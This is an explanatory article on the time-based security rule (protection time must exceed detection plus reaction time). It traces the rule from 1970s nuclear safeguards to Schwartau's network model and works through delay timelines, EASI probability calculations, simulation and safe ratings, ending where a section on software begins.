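# Protection time longer than detection plus reaction time: using the rule to set security delays

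## What the rule says and where it comes from

Time-based security is a way of judging a defence by comparing lengths of time. Its central rule is that a barrier must hold for longer than the defenders need to notice an attack and stop it:

P > D + R

Engineers working on the security of nuclear sites used a form of this rule in the 1970s, and the American security consultant Winn Schwartau applied it to computer networks in the 1990s. The letters stand for three times:

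- Protection time (P) is how long a barrier or delay keeps an attack from doing its harm, counting from the start of the attack.
- Detection time (D) runs from the start of the attack until someone or something has recognised it as an attack. It includes assessment, the work of deciding whether an alarm is real.
- Reaction time (R) runs from that recognition until the defenders have stopped the attack. Physical security specialists call it response time.

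P and D both start when the attack starts, and R starts when D ends. D + R is therefore also measured from the start of the attack, so one can compare it with P.

Peer to Peer (2025), the magazine of the legal technology association ILTA, gives the simple example of a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who take another five to respond. If the alarm trips as soon as thieves touch the safe, D + R is seven minutes. A safe that resists their drill for ten minutes leaves three minutes to spare, but if it resists for only six, the thieves can leave a minute before the police arrive. If the sensor instead sits behind the safe door and trips only when the drill breaks through at minute ten, D becomes twelve minutes and D + R becomes seventeen, so the ten-minute safe falls seven minutes short.

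A quick alarm is not enough either. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight to Rome in February 2014 and told ground control about it. He landed in Geneva at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays. Detection took almost no effort because the hijacker had reported himself, but the air force could not have reacted until nearly two hours after he had reached his goal.

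### Nuclear sites in the 1970s

Sandia Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, was building computer models of attacks on nuclear facilities by 1974, according to *Safeguards Methodology Development History* by Chapman, Bennett and colleagues. The early models simulated a group of attackers on a single path, including the fight with the guards, and ran too slowly for anyone to test every plausible attack. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, estimated only how likely the defenders were to respond in time to interrupt the attack, and a programmable pocket calculator could do the computation.

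Bennett and Sasser (1978) stated the principle behind the rule in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*. To avert a determined theft or sabotage attempt, the response force must learn of it early enough to arrive and interrupt the attackers before they finish. Sandia Laboratories' *A Systematic Approach to the Conceptual Design of Physical Protection Systems* (1978), written for the US Department of Energy, uses the same condition in its simplest test of a design, which is the probability that the system detects the attackers while they still need at least as much time to finish as the guards need to respond.

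Sandia (2024) still teaches its version of the rule, which starts the clock at detection and requires the guards' response time, R, to be shorter than the delay that remains on the attackers' path. By the moment of detection the attackers have used up D of their total P, so the remaining delay is P − D. The condition is therefore P − D > R, which is equivalent to P > D + R.

Sandia's way of counting does bring out something that the usual form hides. Its slides put it as "There is no delay without detection". Take a fence with no sensor on it, which costs an intruder three minutes to climb. Doubling its height might cost him six. That adds three minutes to P, but it adds three minutes to D as well, because nobody learns of him until he has reached the first sensor on the other side. The defenders have paid for a taller fence and gained nothing by the rule. (The same slides insist on assessment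 too: an alarm that no operator has checked does not count as detection.)

### Schwartau and the case against walls

Schwartau traces his version of the rule to bar napkins, not to nuclear safeguards. In an article for Times Higher Education, he describes a February afternoon in Warsaw when his hosts were five hours late, and he and a companion called Bob passed the time working out how to measure a network's security. Bob was evidently Bob Ayers, formerly of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the US military, since the publisher's synopsis of Schwartau's *Time Based Security* credits conversations with Ayers over a period of years. Ayers (1996) had given a briefing, *Developing the Information Warfare Defense*, on the agency's role in defending information systems against attack.

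It is uncertain which year the model originated. Schwartau's slides for the conference Hack in Paris (2015) date the original model to 1994, while Melton, in *Time-Based Security Fundamentals*, a post on Schwartau's own website, puts the Warsaw evening in 1996. Conversations that went on for years could account for both dates. The publication dates are clearer. Schwartau presented the model at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 1998, in a talk titled *Introducing the Time Based Security model and applying military strategies* (1998). Schwartau's article *Time-based security explained* (1998) appeared in the journal *Computers & Security* the same year, followed by the book *Time Based Security* (1999). Farhang and Grossklags, who later turned the idea into a formal game between attacker and defender, credit the book with introducing it informally.

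He was arguing against what he calls fortress mentality, the belief that high enough walls will keep attackers out. He cites Troy, the Great Wall of China and the Maginot Line as proof that anyone who sends enough men, horses or tanks against a static wall will eventually get past it. The history supports that conclusion only loosely. By his own account, the walls of Troy held the Greeks off for nine years, which is a very long protection time. Detection failed because the Trojans did not recognise the horse as an attack. On this reading, Troy supports the rule better than it supports the claim that walls are useless.

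His argument about networks is stronger, and it does not depend on Troy. A company connects its computers to the outside world because it wants data to flow both ways, so it cannot cut itself off. The connections change constantly, and administrators do not know every way in and out. Partner firms connect networks of unknown quality. Researchers and criminals keep finding flaws that have no fix yet, and fixes take time to install and do not always work. Staff misconfigure security products, or switch them off for an audit and forget to switch them back on. A test of the defences therefore shows only how well they worked at the time.

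### Setting protection to zero

The maker of a bank vault can measure its protection time, P, by timing how long a torch of known temperature takes to burn through a known thickness of metal. The vault's rating is based on that time. Schwartau, writing in *Cyber Defense Magazine*, points out that nobody can do this for a firewall, and that no vendor will guarantee one. He therefore sets P to zero for software.

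This is a convention for dealing with ignorance. The firewall may in fact hold for a week, but a defender who cannot show that it will hold for even a minute should not count on the minute. Once P is zero the rule can never be satisfied, because D + R is always more than nothing. What is left is a quantity to measure and reduce, which Schwartau calls exposure time:

E = D + R, when P = 0

E is how long an attacker can act unhindered. He calculates it for a company network and for a jewellery shop whose window breaks with one hammer blow.

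| | Jewellery shop | Company network |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 second, for the alarm to register breaking glass | 10 seconds, for an intrusion detection system |
| Passing on the alarm | 20 seconds to dial the police, 20 for them to check the call, 20 to send a car | 2 minutes to notify someone |
| Travel | 1 minute, though it may take 4 | 5 minutes to reach a place where that person can act |
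| Stopping the attack | not counted | 2 minutes |
| Exposure time (E) | 2 minutes 1 second | 9 minutes 10 seconds |

Schwartau counts the police's check of the call as reaction. By the definitions above, it is assessment and belongs to D, which makes the shop's D 41 seconds and its R 80 seconds. The total is 121 seconds either way, so either classification works as long as the total includes the check exactly once.

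The choice of travel time matters more. Schwartau uses the shortest drive because he takes the point of view of the robbers, who want to leave before a car could arrive. That estimate is cautious for an attacker but optimistic for a defender, so the owner has to consider the longest drive. If the car takes four minutes, exposure is five minutes and one second, and robbers who somehow know this can take their time.

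In the network example, detection accounts for only 10 of the 550 seconds of exposure. An instant detector would still leave nine minutes, whereas a duty officer already at the right console would cut the exposure by more than half. Schwartau calls reaction the most critical part of the model and the part that companies overlook. His figures for it are also optimistic. He allows five minutes for travel "so as not to embarrass" his audiences, and he mentions that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

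Schwartau then asks managers, lawyers and auditors what an intruder could do to the company with unlimited access for 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Security staff supply the time, but valuing the possible losses takes people who know the business. Those losses can be serious even when the time looks short. Schneier (2003), in *The Speed of Security*, cites the Slammer worm of January 2003, a program that spread by itself between computers, doubling its reach every 8.5 seconds and infecting more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Schneier concludes that companies need trained people watching their networks around the clock. That would have removed the 64-hour weekend gap, but a team that took Schwartau's nine minutes to react would have finished at about the same time as the worm.

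### A delay whose length the designer chooses

Under the rule, P can come from something other than a wall. Sandia's slides list distance as a source of delay, along with walls and doors. Schwartau gives a Cold War example with no barrier, in which the United States had about 18 to 22 minutes to launch its missiles before Soviet ones could destroy them, and the whole chain of warning and command had to fit within that time.

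An imposed delay can also provide protection time. The system waits between receiving a request for an action and carrying out the action, and someone can cancel it during that wait. A bank may hold a large transfer for some hours before it sends the money. A company may keep a deletion that an AI agent has requested in a queue until the next day.

Such a delay is protection of a special kind because its length does not depend on the attacker's tools. Thieves with a hotter torch get through a vault sooner, and a firewall's protection may vanish on the day someone finds a new flaw. A four-hour hold lasts four hours for a clumsy attacker and for a brilliant one, provided that neither can tamper with the clock or get the same thing done by another route. Schwartau had to put P at zero because he could not measure it. For an imposed delay, the designer estimates D and R and then sets P:

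imposed delay > D + R

Using the figures for the company network, the delay must exceed 9 minutes and 10 seconds. If notification can take 64 hours, the delay must exceed 64 hours, 7 minutes and 10 seconds. The designer no longer has to estimate protection time, but the accuracy of the result still depends on the estimates of detection and reaction time.

An attacker may steal a password weeks before using it to request a payment, and protection time (P) strictly starts at the theft. But if nothing could have raised an alarm during those weeks, they add equally to P and detection time (D), as a fence without a sensor does. The designer can then ignore those weeks and measure both times from the request.

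Others in computing have already proposed adding time on purpose. One of the Hack in Paris slides proposes "delay lines" matched to D + R, which hold incoming data for a set time before passing it on. *'Hyperspeed signalling' could prevent cyber attacks, claim researchers* (Curtis, 2012) reports that engineers at the University of Tulsa argued that slowing network traffic by only a few milliseconds can give a network time to identify malicious data before it reaches its target. A delay that short is enough only where machines handle both detection and reaction.

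Whether the protection time P comes from a physical barrier or a timed delay, the rule assumes that each of the times is measurable, that somebody notices the attack, and that noticing it leads to stopping it.

In *Measure Your Security*, Schwartau proposes a practical way to measure detection and reaction time. The tester injects hostile code, starts a clock and stops it when the security product raises an alarm, then times the reaction in the same way and adds the two. This gives a company measured times, which most companies lack. But the tester picks code that the product ought to detect, so the result may be of little use in predicting the times for a kind of attack that nobody thought to test.

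If nobody notices an attack, there is no detection time to add to the reaction time. Any imposed delay, however long, then runs out, and the system carries out the attacker's request.

Bennett and Sasser assumed that the guards who arrived would be strong enough to at least hold the attackers until help came. Schwartau has seen companies almost come to a halt in the middle of an attack because they had no policy for responding to one. With an imposed delay, stopping an attack only means cancelling the delayed action, but the person who sees the alarm still needs the authority to cancel it.

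## Drawing the timeline and calculating the chance of stopping an attack

The rule P > D + R uses a single length of time each for protection, detection and reaction. But a real attack consists of several tasks, and a site usually has several sensors, any of which may miss the attacker. Analysts therefore draw the attacker's tasks and the defenders' steps on one time axis. They use this timeline to calculate the probability of interruption, which is the chance that the defenders arrive or act before the attacker finishes.

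### One axis for both sides

Bennett and Sasser give an example small enough to work through by hand. A saboteur wants to destroy a vital component inside a nuclear facility. He needs 2 minutes to get through the boundary fence, 2 to cross the open ground behind it, 3 to break through a locked outer door, 0.5 to go down a corridor, 3 to break through a second locked door, and 0.1 to reach the component and wreck it. The total is 10.6 minutes.

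Three sensors may detect him. A camera has a 30 per cent chance of detecting him at minute 3, when he is halfway across the open ground. A sensor on each door has a 97 per cent chance of detecting him as he gets through, at minute 7 for the outer door and minute 10.5 for the inner door. The guards arrive four minutes after a sensor trips.

```
Minute           0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9    10
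Saboteur         |fence    |open area|outer door    |  |inner door    |
Sensors                         1                   2                3
Guards, sensor 1                |===================|
Guards, sensor 2                                    |===================|
```

If the camera detects the intruder, the guards arrive at minute 7, while he still has to get through the corridor and the inner door. If the outer door sensor is the first to detect him, they arrive at minute 11, after he finishes the attack at minute 10.6.

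The guards' four minutes start when a sensor trips, so they have to include the time an operator takes to check the alarm. A similar drawing in the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* divides the defenders' line into two parts. One runs from the first signal to confirmed detection and, by the definitions above, is part of D. The other runs from confirmed detection to the moment the guards confront the attacker, and is R.

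Tsvetkov (2024), in *An Innovative Approach for Vulnerability Assessment*, lists typical times for each step of the defenders' response at an imaginary research reactor: 10 seconds for first sensing, 10 for detection, 5 for assessing the alarm, 20 for the guards to gather, 10 to prepare, 60 to travel and 15 to deploy. Travel takes almost half of the 130 seconds, so a faster alarm would save little time.

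### Why an average detection time misleads

The IAEA, like Sandia, counts only the delay after the first detection. For a site with one alarm that never fails, this is equivalent to P > D + R.

When several alarms can fail, D varies from attack to attack. For the saboteur, it is 3 minutes in 30 per cent of attacks, 7 minutes in 68 per cent and 10.5 minutes in 2 per cent. In about one attack in 1,600, nobody notices him.

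On these figures, the guards arrive in time only when the camera works, which is in three attacks out of ten. Putting the average D into the rule hides this. Over the attacks that somebody notices, D averages 5.9 minutes. Adding the guards' four minutes gives 9.9, which is less than 10.6, so the site appears to pass with 0.7 minutes to spare. The average is misleading because it combines early detections, which leave more time than the guards need, with late ones, which leave too little, and extra time in one attack can't make up for a shortage in another.

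The designer therefore has to apply the rule to each sensor separately, then calculate the chance that at least one of the sensors that satisfy the rule will detect the attacker.

### The critical detection point

The critical detection point is the last point on the attacker's path at which detection still leaves enough time to stop the attack. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, describe how analysts at Sandia National Laboratories and elsewhere find this point with pencil and paper. They add up the task times backwards from the end of the attack until the total exceeds the response time.

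Adding the saboteur's task times backward from the end of the attack gives 0.1 minutes for the last task, 3.1 with the inner door and 3.6 with the corridor, which is still less than the required four. The outer door brings the total to 6.6, so the critical detection point falls within the three minutes he spends on that door. It is four minutes before the end, at minute 6.6 of the attack. The outer door sensor trips at minute 7, which is 24 seconds too late.

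The IAEA uses the term for the last sensor that is early enough, which here is the camera, and calls the sensors up to that point timely. Its formula counts only those:

Probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the detection probabilities of the k timely sensors. The attacker gets through only if every timely sensor misses him, so the formula multiplies the chances of a miss and subtracts the product from one. The camera is the only timely sensor in the example, so the result is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Wrongly including all three sensors would give 1 − 0.7 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.999, which is the chance that somebody notices the saboteur at some point, even if too late to stop him.

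The formula also shows where extra delay is worth paying for. Suppose the owner can afford one more minute of it:

- At the fence, the minute comes before any sensor and changes nothing.
- At the outer door, it comes after the camera but before the door sensor. The camera already gave the guards enough time, and the door sensor still trips 3.6 minutes before the end. The chance stays at 0.3.
- At the inner door, it leaves 4.6 minutes after the outer door sensor trips, which makes that sensor timely. The chance rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.98.

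The attack lasts 11.6 minutes in all three cases. A delay imposed on a payment or a deletion is like the minute at the inner door, if something can raise the alarm when the request arrives or soon after.

Attackers can also calculate the timeline, and Rivera and colleagues point out that their best plan may be to avoid detection up to the critical point and hurry after it, when an alarm no longer matters. The analyst therefore cannot give a wall one fixed delay time and one fixed detection probability, because both depend on the attacker's method. Hand tools may be slow but quiet, and explosives fast but loud, so a sensible attacker might use hand tools on the outer wall and explosives on the inner one.

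### The weakest path and the fight at the end

So far the saboteur has had only one way in. The IAEA describes an imaginary site with a fence and a gate around it and two doors and two walls further in. An attacker can go through either outer barrier and then any of the four inner ones, which makes eight paths. The analyst calculates the probability of interruption for each path and judges the design by the lowest.

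An average would mislead here too. If the probability of stopping an attack were 0.95 on seven of the paths and 0.35 on the eighth, the average would be 0.875, but an attacker who had studied the site would take the eighth. Strengthening the other seven would not help stop that attacker.

A large site has too many paths to check by hand, because an attacker can defeat each barrier in several ways. He can open a locked door with a key, pick the lock, kick the door in or blow it open. Sandia wrote two programs to analyze the paths, first ASSESS and then ATLAS. According to Rivera and colleagues, both programs contain a library of such methods, with a time and a detection probability for each, and search for the paths with the lowest probability of interruption.

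How much an attacker gains from knowing the weakest path depends on the site. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulated 100,000 attacks on an imaginary research institute for each of several kinds of attacker. The probability of interruption was 0.86 for attackers who chose their path at random and 0.83 for those who knew the weakest path. The small gap suggests that the institute's paths were about equally strong. Help from an insider mattered more. An insider who removed both a detection element and a delay element from the weakest path lowered the probability from 0.83 to 0.73. Removing only the delay element lowered it to 0.77, and removing only the detection element lowered it to 0.81.

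Interruption means only that enough guards have arrived in time to confront the attackers. They still have to win, so the IAEA multiplies two probabilities:

Probability of effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

Neutralisation means that the guards kill or capture the attackers, or that the attackers give up. If the guards arrive in time in nine attacks out of ten and neutralise the attackers in seven out of ten of those cases, they stop 63 per cent of attacks. Analysts estimate the chance of neutralisation from expert judgement, mathematical models, simulated combat, exercises or past events. The IAEA acknowledges that no method accounts for everything that affects a fight, and that an estimate based on only a few exercises is less reliable.

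Multiplying the two probabilities also treats them as easier to separate than they are. Some analysts estimate the chance of winning by starting the simulated fight with the attackers at the critical detection point. The IAEA objects that this point is usually at or near the target, and that assuming nobody detected the attackers earlier is often unrealistic. Guards warned earlier might be in better positions when the fight began.

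### EASI

The IAEA's formula treats a sensor as either early enough or worthless. The outer door sensor is only 24 seconds late, but it would still lead to the saboteur's capture on a day when he struggles with the inner door or the guards drive fast. Bennett's method, EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), replaces the yes or no with a probability.

The analyst needs an average and a standard deviation for every task and for the response time. (The standard deviation measures how far the actual times typically stray from the average.) The analyst also needs each sensor's detection probability and the chance that an alarm gets through to the guards, which is 0.9 in the example. The calculation then has five steps, of which the first four apply to each sensor in turn:

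1. Add up the average times of the tasks that remain when the sensor trips. Square their standard deviations and add those up as well.
2. Subtract the average response time from the average time left. Call the result μ. Add the square of the response time's standard deviation to the squares from step 1, and take the square root of the total. Call this σ.
3. Find the chance that the guards arrive in time. If both times follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), so does the difference between them, and the guards are in time whenever the difference is above zero. Bennett and Sasser approximate this chance with a logistic formula that a pocket calculator can handle: e^(1.7μ/σ) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ)).
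4. Multiply the sensor's detection probability by the chance that its alarm gets through.
5. For each sensor, multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 by the chance that no earlier alarm got through. Add up the products for all the sensors.

For the outer door sensor, the remaining tasks take 0.5 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.6 minutes. Their standard deviations are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.02 minutes, and the squares add up to 0.1004. The guards take 4 minutes, with a standard deviation of 0.16 minutes (about ten seconds), which squared is 0.0256. So μ is 3.6 − 4 = −0.4, and σ is the square root of 0.1004 + 0.0256 = 0.126, which is 0.355. Dividing μ by σ gives −1.127, and 1.7 times that is −1.916. Since e^(−1.916) is 0.147, the chance that the guards arrive in time is approximately 0.147 ÷ 1.147 = 0.128. The exact normal distribution gives 0.130, a difference of only 0.002.

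The same steps for all three sensors give the following figures, with times in minutes:

| | Camera | Outer door sensor | Inner door sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time left | 7.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Time left minus response time (μ) | 3.6 | −0.4 | −3.9 |
| Standard deviation of the difference (σ) | 0.506 | 0.355 | 0.161 |
| Chance of arriving in time | 1.000 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| Chance of an alarm | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.270 | 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873 | 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873 |
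| Chance that no earlier alarm got through | 1 | 0.730 | 0.093 |
| Contribution | 0.270 | 0.082 | 0.000 |

The contributions add up to a 0.35 chance of stopping the attack, so the defenders lose almost two attacks out of three, even though the attack takes 10.6 minutes and the response only four. The two good sensors detect the intruder too late to help much. On their own they would give a probability of only 0.11, so a camera that misses seven intruders out of ten does more to protect this site than both of them together.

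Bennett and Sasser then try two improvements. If a better camera detects the saboteur with a probability of 0.8, the chance of a camera alarm becomes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.873 × 0.128 = 0.75

If the owner keeps the old camera but halves the response time to two minutes, the outer door sensor leaves 1.6 minutes more than the guards need. The chance that they arrive in time after its alarm rises from 0.128 to 0.9995:

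0.27 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.9995 = 0.91

Faster guards help more than a better camera because they can respond in time to a sensor that already detects 97 per cent of intruders. The extra minute at the inner door works in the same way and gives a 0.87 chance of stopping the attack. The simple formula gave 0.98, partly because it leaves out the chance that an alarm fails to get through. Which of the three is the best value depends on their costs, which EASI does not include.

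In a second example, a thief has to carry nuclear material out of the same kind of site. His attack lasts 15.2 minutes, and the guards still take four minutes on average to respond. The inner door delays him for five minutes instead of three, and he needs another 3.5 minutes to take the material and get away. The outer door sensor therefore trips 9.2 minutes before the end of the attack, and the probability of interruption is 0.91. The result depends so heavily on the attacker's goal that giving the site a single score would be a mistake.

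### How much the assumptions matter

With the faster guards, the chance of interrupting an attack is 0.91, even though each alarm has only a 0.9 chance of reaching them. This is possible because the 1978 formula gives every alarm its own independent chance of getting through, so if the message from the camera fails, the message from the door may still get through. That is reasonable if messages fail because an operator is briefly distracted, but if the radio is dead for the first alarm, it will also be dead for the second. Rivera and colleagues write the formula with a single chance of communication for the whole attack. The result for the faster guards is then 0.88, and the result for the original example barely changes.

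Two sensors that each detect nine intruders out of ten will together miss one in a hundred, but only if they fail independently. If both fail for the same reason, such as a power cut or an insider with the right key, the pair may detect no more intruders than one sensor would.

The spread of the response time has a larger effect. In the 1978 example it is 4 per cent of the average. Ozkutuk and Chirayath use 30 per cent, a figure they attribute to tests at Sandia. With a 30 per cent spread, the probability in the saboteur example rises from 0.35 to 0.50. The guards' average time is unchanged, but they usually arrive too late after the outer door alarm, so more variation means they arrive in time more often. For guards who need only two minutes, the same change lowers the probability slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90, because they are nearly always in time and more variation makes them late more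 often. An analyst who doesn't know the spread can therefore overestimate or underestimate the probability.

The normal distribution itself is a smaller problem in this example. Rivera and colleagues object that it allows negative task times. This practically never happens with the saboteur's tasks because their standard deviations are so small, but with a standard deviation of half the average, about 2 per cent of the simulated times would be negative. Rivera and colleagues use the lognormal distribution for their own calculations, which has no values below zero and a long tail of slow attempts.

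Bennett and Sasser also assume that the task times are independent, so a saboteur who crosses the corridor slowly is no more likely to be slow at the inner door. In reality, a skilled team will probably be quick at everything. If all of the saboteur's tasks run fast or slow together, their standard deviations add directly, and the result rises only to 0.38. Both changes would matter more for a long attack with widely varying task times.

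Analysts who work with fixed times instead of distributions often make cautious assumptions, such as short times for the attacker, long times for the guards and low detection probabilities, and the effects accumulate. Rivera and colleagues give an example with seven barriers and 28 tasks, in which the average times add up to 53.8 minutes. Halving every average, a customary way to allow for highly capable attackers, leaves 26.9 minutes. Guards who need 30 minutes have plenty of time after an early alarm if the attack takes 53.8 minutes, but if it takes 26.9 they arrive too late even when the alarm sounds at the very start.

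The result can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. Blowing a hole in a wall can be treated as one task or as six: placing the charge, retreating, detonating it, waiting for the debris to settle, walking back and clearing the hole. Cautious time estimates for the six tasks may add up to much less than a single cautious estimate for the whole job.

### What simulation added

EASI gives one number for one path, with no estimate of its error. Later researchers used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the attack thousands of times with new random values each time. A summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, JAEA (2014), describes an effort to estimate the probability of interruption and its uncertainty. Ozkutuk and Chirayath drew new detection probabilities for every run, and their results for attackers without inside help had a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07.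 Using a normal, Poisson or uniform distribution for those probabilities made little difference.

They also let the critical detection point vary with the attacker's path. Tsvetkov found that it moves even on a single path, because task times vary. In 1,000 simulated attacks on his imaginary reactor, the latest useful place to detect the intruder was most often the reinforced concrete wall, the last barrier on the way in, but in some runs it was as early as the outer fence. If the only good sensor is at the usual critical point, it will sometimes detect the intruder too late.

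Tsvetkov's intruder needed 315 seconds on average and the defenders needed 174. The defenders were too late in 1.2 per cent of the runs. This result is not comparable with the much worse one in the saboteur example, because Tsvetkov subtracts the defenders' total time from the intruder's. This in effect times both from the outer fence and assumes that a sensor there never fails.

His figures do illustrate a danger in adding up typical times. The defenders' seven steps add up to 130 seconds, 44 less than the simulated average. Each step can take far longer than usual but hardly any less, and this lopsidedness accounts for about 29 of the 44 seconds. (His published inputs do not explain the rest.)

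A simulation can also represent behaviour that a formula leaves out. Jordan, Snell and colleagues (1998) rank models on six levels of realism in *Discrete-Event Simulation for the Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*. Models on the lowest level use fixed times, and those on the second, including EASI, use distributions. The third and fourth levels simulate the attack in detail, and on the fourth a computer controls the guards and attackers. On the fifth, people act as commanders, and on the sixth they play the individual guards and attackers.

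In the program that Jordan and colleagues built, guards and intruders move through a map of the building. A guard can take the shortest route to an alarm or chase an intruder, and an intruder who sees a guard can run away. The response time depends on where everyone is, whereas EASI uses the same four minutes wherever the alarm comes from. But a single run of a game at the highest level of realism can occupy dozens of people in real time, so nobody can repeat it often enough to estimate a small probability.

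Another weakness of simulation is that simulated attackers who choose their routes at random may never take the worst path, however many runs the analyst makes. Rivera and colleagues report that analysts often use a program such as ATLAS to search all the paths with simple fixed times, and then simulate the most dangerous ones in detail.

### Attacks through the computer network

In all of these methods, an attacker meets the sensors and locks only on the way in. But an attacker who gets into the computers that run them can change them in advance. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) gave the example of hackers who disable a sensor before a physical attack. On the timeline, this reduces that sensor's detection probability to zero without any visible change at the site.

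In *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, MacDonald, Clements and colleagues tried to put physical and cyber attacks on one timeline. They first adapted ATLAS, but it could not represent the interaction between the two, so they built a prototype called PACRAT (Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool). Its map links rooms, buildings, network zones and levels of computer access. In their first test, the target was an electrical substation switch that an attacker could open by hand or by computer.

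The attacker in PACRAT moves stealthily until somebody detects him and then as fast as he can. He wins if he finishes before a fixed response time has passed since the first detection. In PACRAT, an action in one place can also weaken the defences everywhere else. An intruder who takes over the access-control server can open every password-controlled lock on the site, so a design that relies on three such locks would lose all of their delay at once.

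MacDonald and colleagues report that one system they examined was much more secure than its operators had assumed, because its alarms and its access control ran separately. An analyst can find such strengths or weaknesses from the map before knowing any of the times.

In the sample values that MacDonald and colleagues publish, a host firewall, two-factor authentication and a program that controls which devices may join the network all have the same delay and the same 25 per cent chance of detection. The delay is also twice as long for an attacker in a hurry as for a stealthy one, although the hurried attacker is supposed to be faster. They call these values notional and acknowledge that measured ones are not widely available for computer safeguards. The owner can use a simulation based on such values to find a route through the lock server, but not to estimate how often the defenders would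 win.

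## Estimating how long the protection holds

The source of the task times on an attacker's timeline depends on the type of protection. For a steel safe, they come from timed attacks by professional testers. Nobody can test software in quite the same way, so its defenders look at how fast past attackers moved. The designer of an imposed delay knows its length in advance, but it protects for that long only if attackers cannot get round it.

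### Safes and walls

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by the tools they resist and for how many minutes. Elkins and Farrar (2000), in *Department of Defense Physical Security Equipment Guide*, list ten classes. TL stands for tools, TR for torches and TX for explosives, and these five classes show the range:

| Rating | Tools | Minutes | Sides tested |
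|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools, lock picks, portable power tools, drills up to half an inch, pressure devices | 15 | Door side |
| TL-30 | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | 30 | Door side |
| TL-30X6 | As for TL-30 | 30 | All six |
| TRTL-60X6 | The same, plus impact tools and a cutting torch | 60 | All six |
| TXTL-60X6 | The same, plus nitroglycerine or similar explosives | 60 | All six |

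The testers have advantages that few burglars have. They study the safe's drawings and then take about 20 minutes to plan the attack, according to *UL Rated Safes*, a page by the safe company American Security Safes. The company's *A TL Rated Safe Guide* says a safe passes the TL-15 test if two testers, with hammers of up to eight pounds and pry bars of up to five feet, cannot open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches within 15 minutes. A round hole of that size is about 2¾ inches across, too small for most people's hands.

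Only time with the tool on the safe counts towards those minutes, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, so changing a drill bit or stopping for breath uses up none of the 15. A real burglary therefore takes longer than the rating. *How Safe Is Your Safe?*, an article in the jewellery trade magazine JCK, cites security experts who think a typical burglar might need three or four times as long. The owner should still use 15 minutes in the rule, because the safe must hold against a burglar who has practised on the same model. In the bank example, where the alarm and the police together take seven minutes, a TL-15 safe leaves eight minutes to spare.

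For a whole building, the designer adds up the times along the attacker's path. A US military building standard, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives this example:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 8–10 seconds |
| Cross open ground | 10 feet per second |
| Break through an outer door, window or wall | 1–2 minutes |
| Break through a hardened inner door | 2–4 minutes |
| Work inside the room | 3 minutes |
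| Total | 8 minutes 39 seconds |

The table does not give the width of the open ground, but the total is right if the attacker runs 600 feet and each of the other steps takes the midpoint of its range. *UFC 4-021-02NF* concludes that guards would arrive in time if they needed five minutes but too late if they needed 11.

The second conclusion depends on the fence having a sensor. If the first sensor is on the outer door and trips when the attacker gets through, he still needs six minutes on average figures, which is enough for the guards. But an attacker who gets through the inner door in two minutes needs only five in all, and the guards have nothing to spare. (The military has since replaced this edition, most recently with *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), so the times illustrate the method and are not current guidance.)

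### What a tested time leaves out

A barrier has a different P for each way of attacking it. Elkins and Farrar give the minimum resistance of the Class 5 steel filing cabinet, which the US General Services Administration approves for classified documents. The cabinet must withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry with hand tools and 30 man-minutes of covert entry, which leaves traces that only an expert would find. It must also withstand 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace, and this is 120 times the minimum for forced entry.

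The Class 6 cabinet has the same ratings for the two quiet methods but none for forced entry. An owner who wrote "20 hours" next to it on a timeline would be assuming that no thief will try to force it open.

A figure in man-minutes also doesn't specify the number of attackers. Ten man-minutes is ten minutes for one person but could be five for two, if both can work on the cabinet at once. Elkins and Farrar describe the UL safe ratings in man-minutes too, but those tests measure elapsed time for a two-person team. The ratings therefore already assume two burglars, though a third might speed up the work or get in the way.

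New tools can shorten P while the barrier stays the same. Locks built to one military specification protected American secrets for more than 30 years before advances in technology made them vulnerable. The government wrote a stricter specification, and the Department of Defense began replacing the locks on its existing cabinets and vault doors. Until its lock was replaced, each cabinet had a lower P than when it was bought, even though it looked the same.

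An attacker may avoid the route that was tested. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), which defines the ratings, tests its basic classes only on the door and front face, so a TL-30 rating doesn't show how long a burglar would need to cut through the back. Thieves can also carry off a small safe and open it at leisure, so UL requires a means of anchoring for any safe under 750 pounds. For buildings, the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* calls for the walls, roof, floor and doors around a protected space to hold for equally long, since the attacker will choose the weakest.

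Physical security specialists deal with all this by testing against a stated attacker and repeating the tests. The US National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides on physical protection systems, tells designers to start from the tools and methods they expect the attacker to have. They may use the manufacturer's figures where these fit that attacker, ask military and police experts, and run timed trials on real barriers. The IAEA handbook has a chapter on periodic testing of equipment. The resulting P is the number of minutes a particular wall holds against particular tools, as of the last test.

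### Why software has no such rating

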